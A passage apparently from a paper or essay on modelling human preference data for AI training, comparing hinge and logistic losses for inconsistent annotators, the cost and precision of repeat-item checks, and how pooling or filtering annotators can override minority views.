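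Slack variables suit Mia because she has a settled preference and the program should allow for her one deviation. If the program can set the margin m of A over B freely, the hinge loss for her answers is 9 max(0, 1 − m) + max(0, 1 + m), which is smallest at m = 1. The best margin would also be 1 if she had chosen A only six times out of ten, so it does not measure how close the split was. For Noor, the hinge loss is 10 at every margin from −1 to 1, so her answers do not determine m within that range.

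A logistic loss uses the proportions, so it gives Mia a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, and Noor a margin of 0, which means a probability of one half. This is right if Noor is indifferent. If she has no opinion, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding these answers or giving them less weight. A target of one half pulls the margin towards zero, but if these answers are excluded, her answers about similar options can determine it.

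For Tom, a margin of 0 is wrong both before and after his change of mind. Asking him again would show whether the new preference lasts. If it does, the program could give his later answers more weight. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest reweighting for genuine changes, noise-tolerant training for random ones, and further questions for people whose preferences are still forming.

Asking again also helps identify which of these cases applies, and decision analysts likewise return a conflict to the person. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a job of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. That many repeats per person would catch the least consistent annotators but measure the others only roughly. If someone's true rate of agreement with their own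 earlier answers is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about nine percentage points.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes the same kind of check and suggests that an employer could tie pay to the agreement rate. That would encourage care, but it would also reward annotators for remembering their first answer and repeating it even if they had changed their minds.

### Disagreement between people

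In one of the hard kidney cases, 52.9% of answers favoured the same patient. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers would give the two patients a utility difference of only 0.12, as if everyone were nearly indifferent. But average stability on this case was 86.4%, so two answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time, compared with about half the time for two answers from different people. Most of the split therefore comes from people disagreeing with each other.

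Averaging one person's answers estimates what that person wants, but averaging across people also determines whose wishes prevail. If 47% of people consistently favour one patient, a policy that follows the majority will always choose the other. Boerstler and colleagues warn that aggregation can dilute minority views in this way. They add that the choice still matters to the patients even when the person deciding is indifferent.

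Removing inconsistent annotators raises the same problem. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency ratios scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and they conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But their ratio also rises when an annotator scores some prompts on a theme as harmless and others as dangerous because the prompts really differ. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove careful annotators along with careless ones, making the remaining group stricter without making it more reliable.
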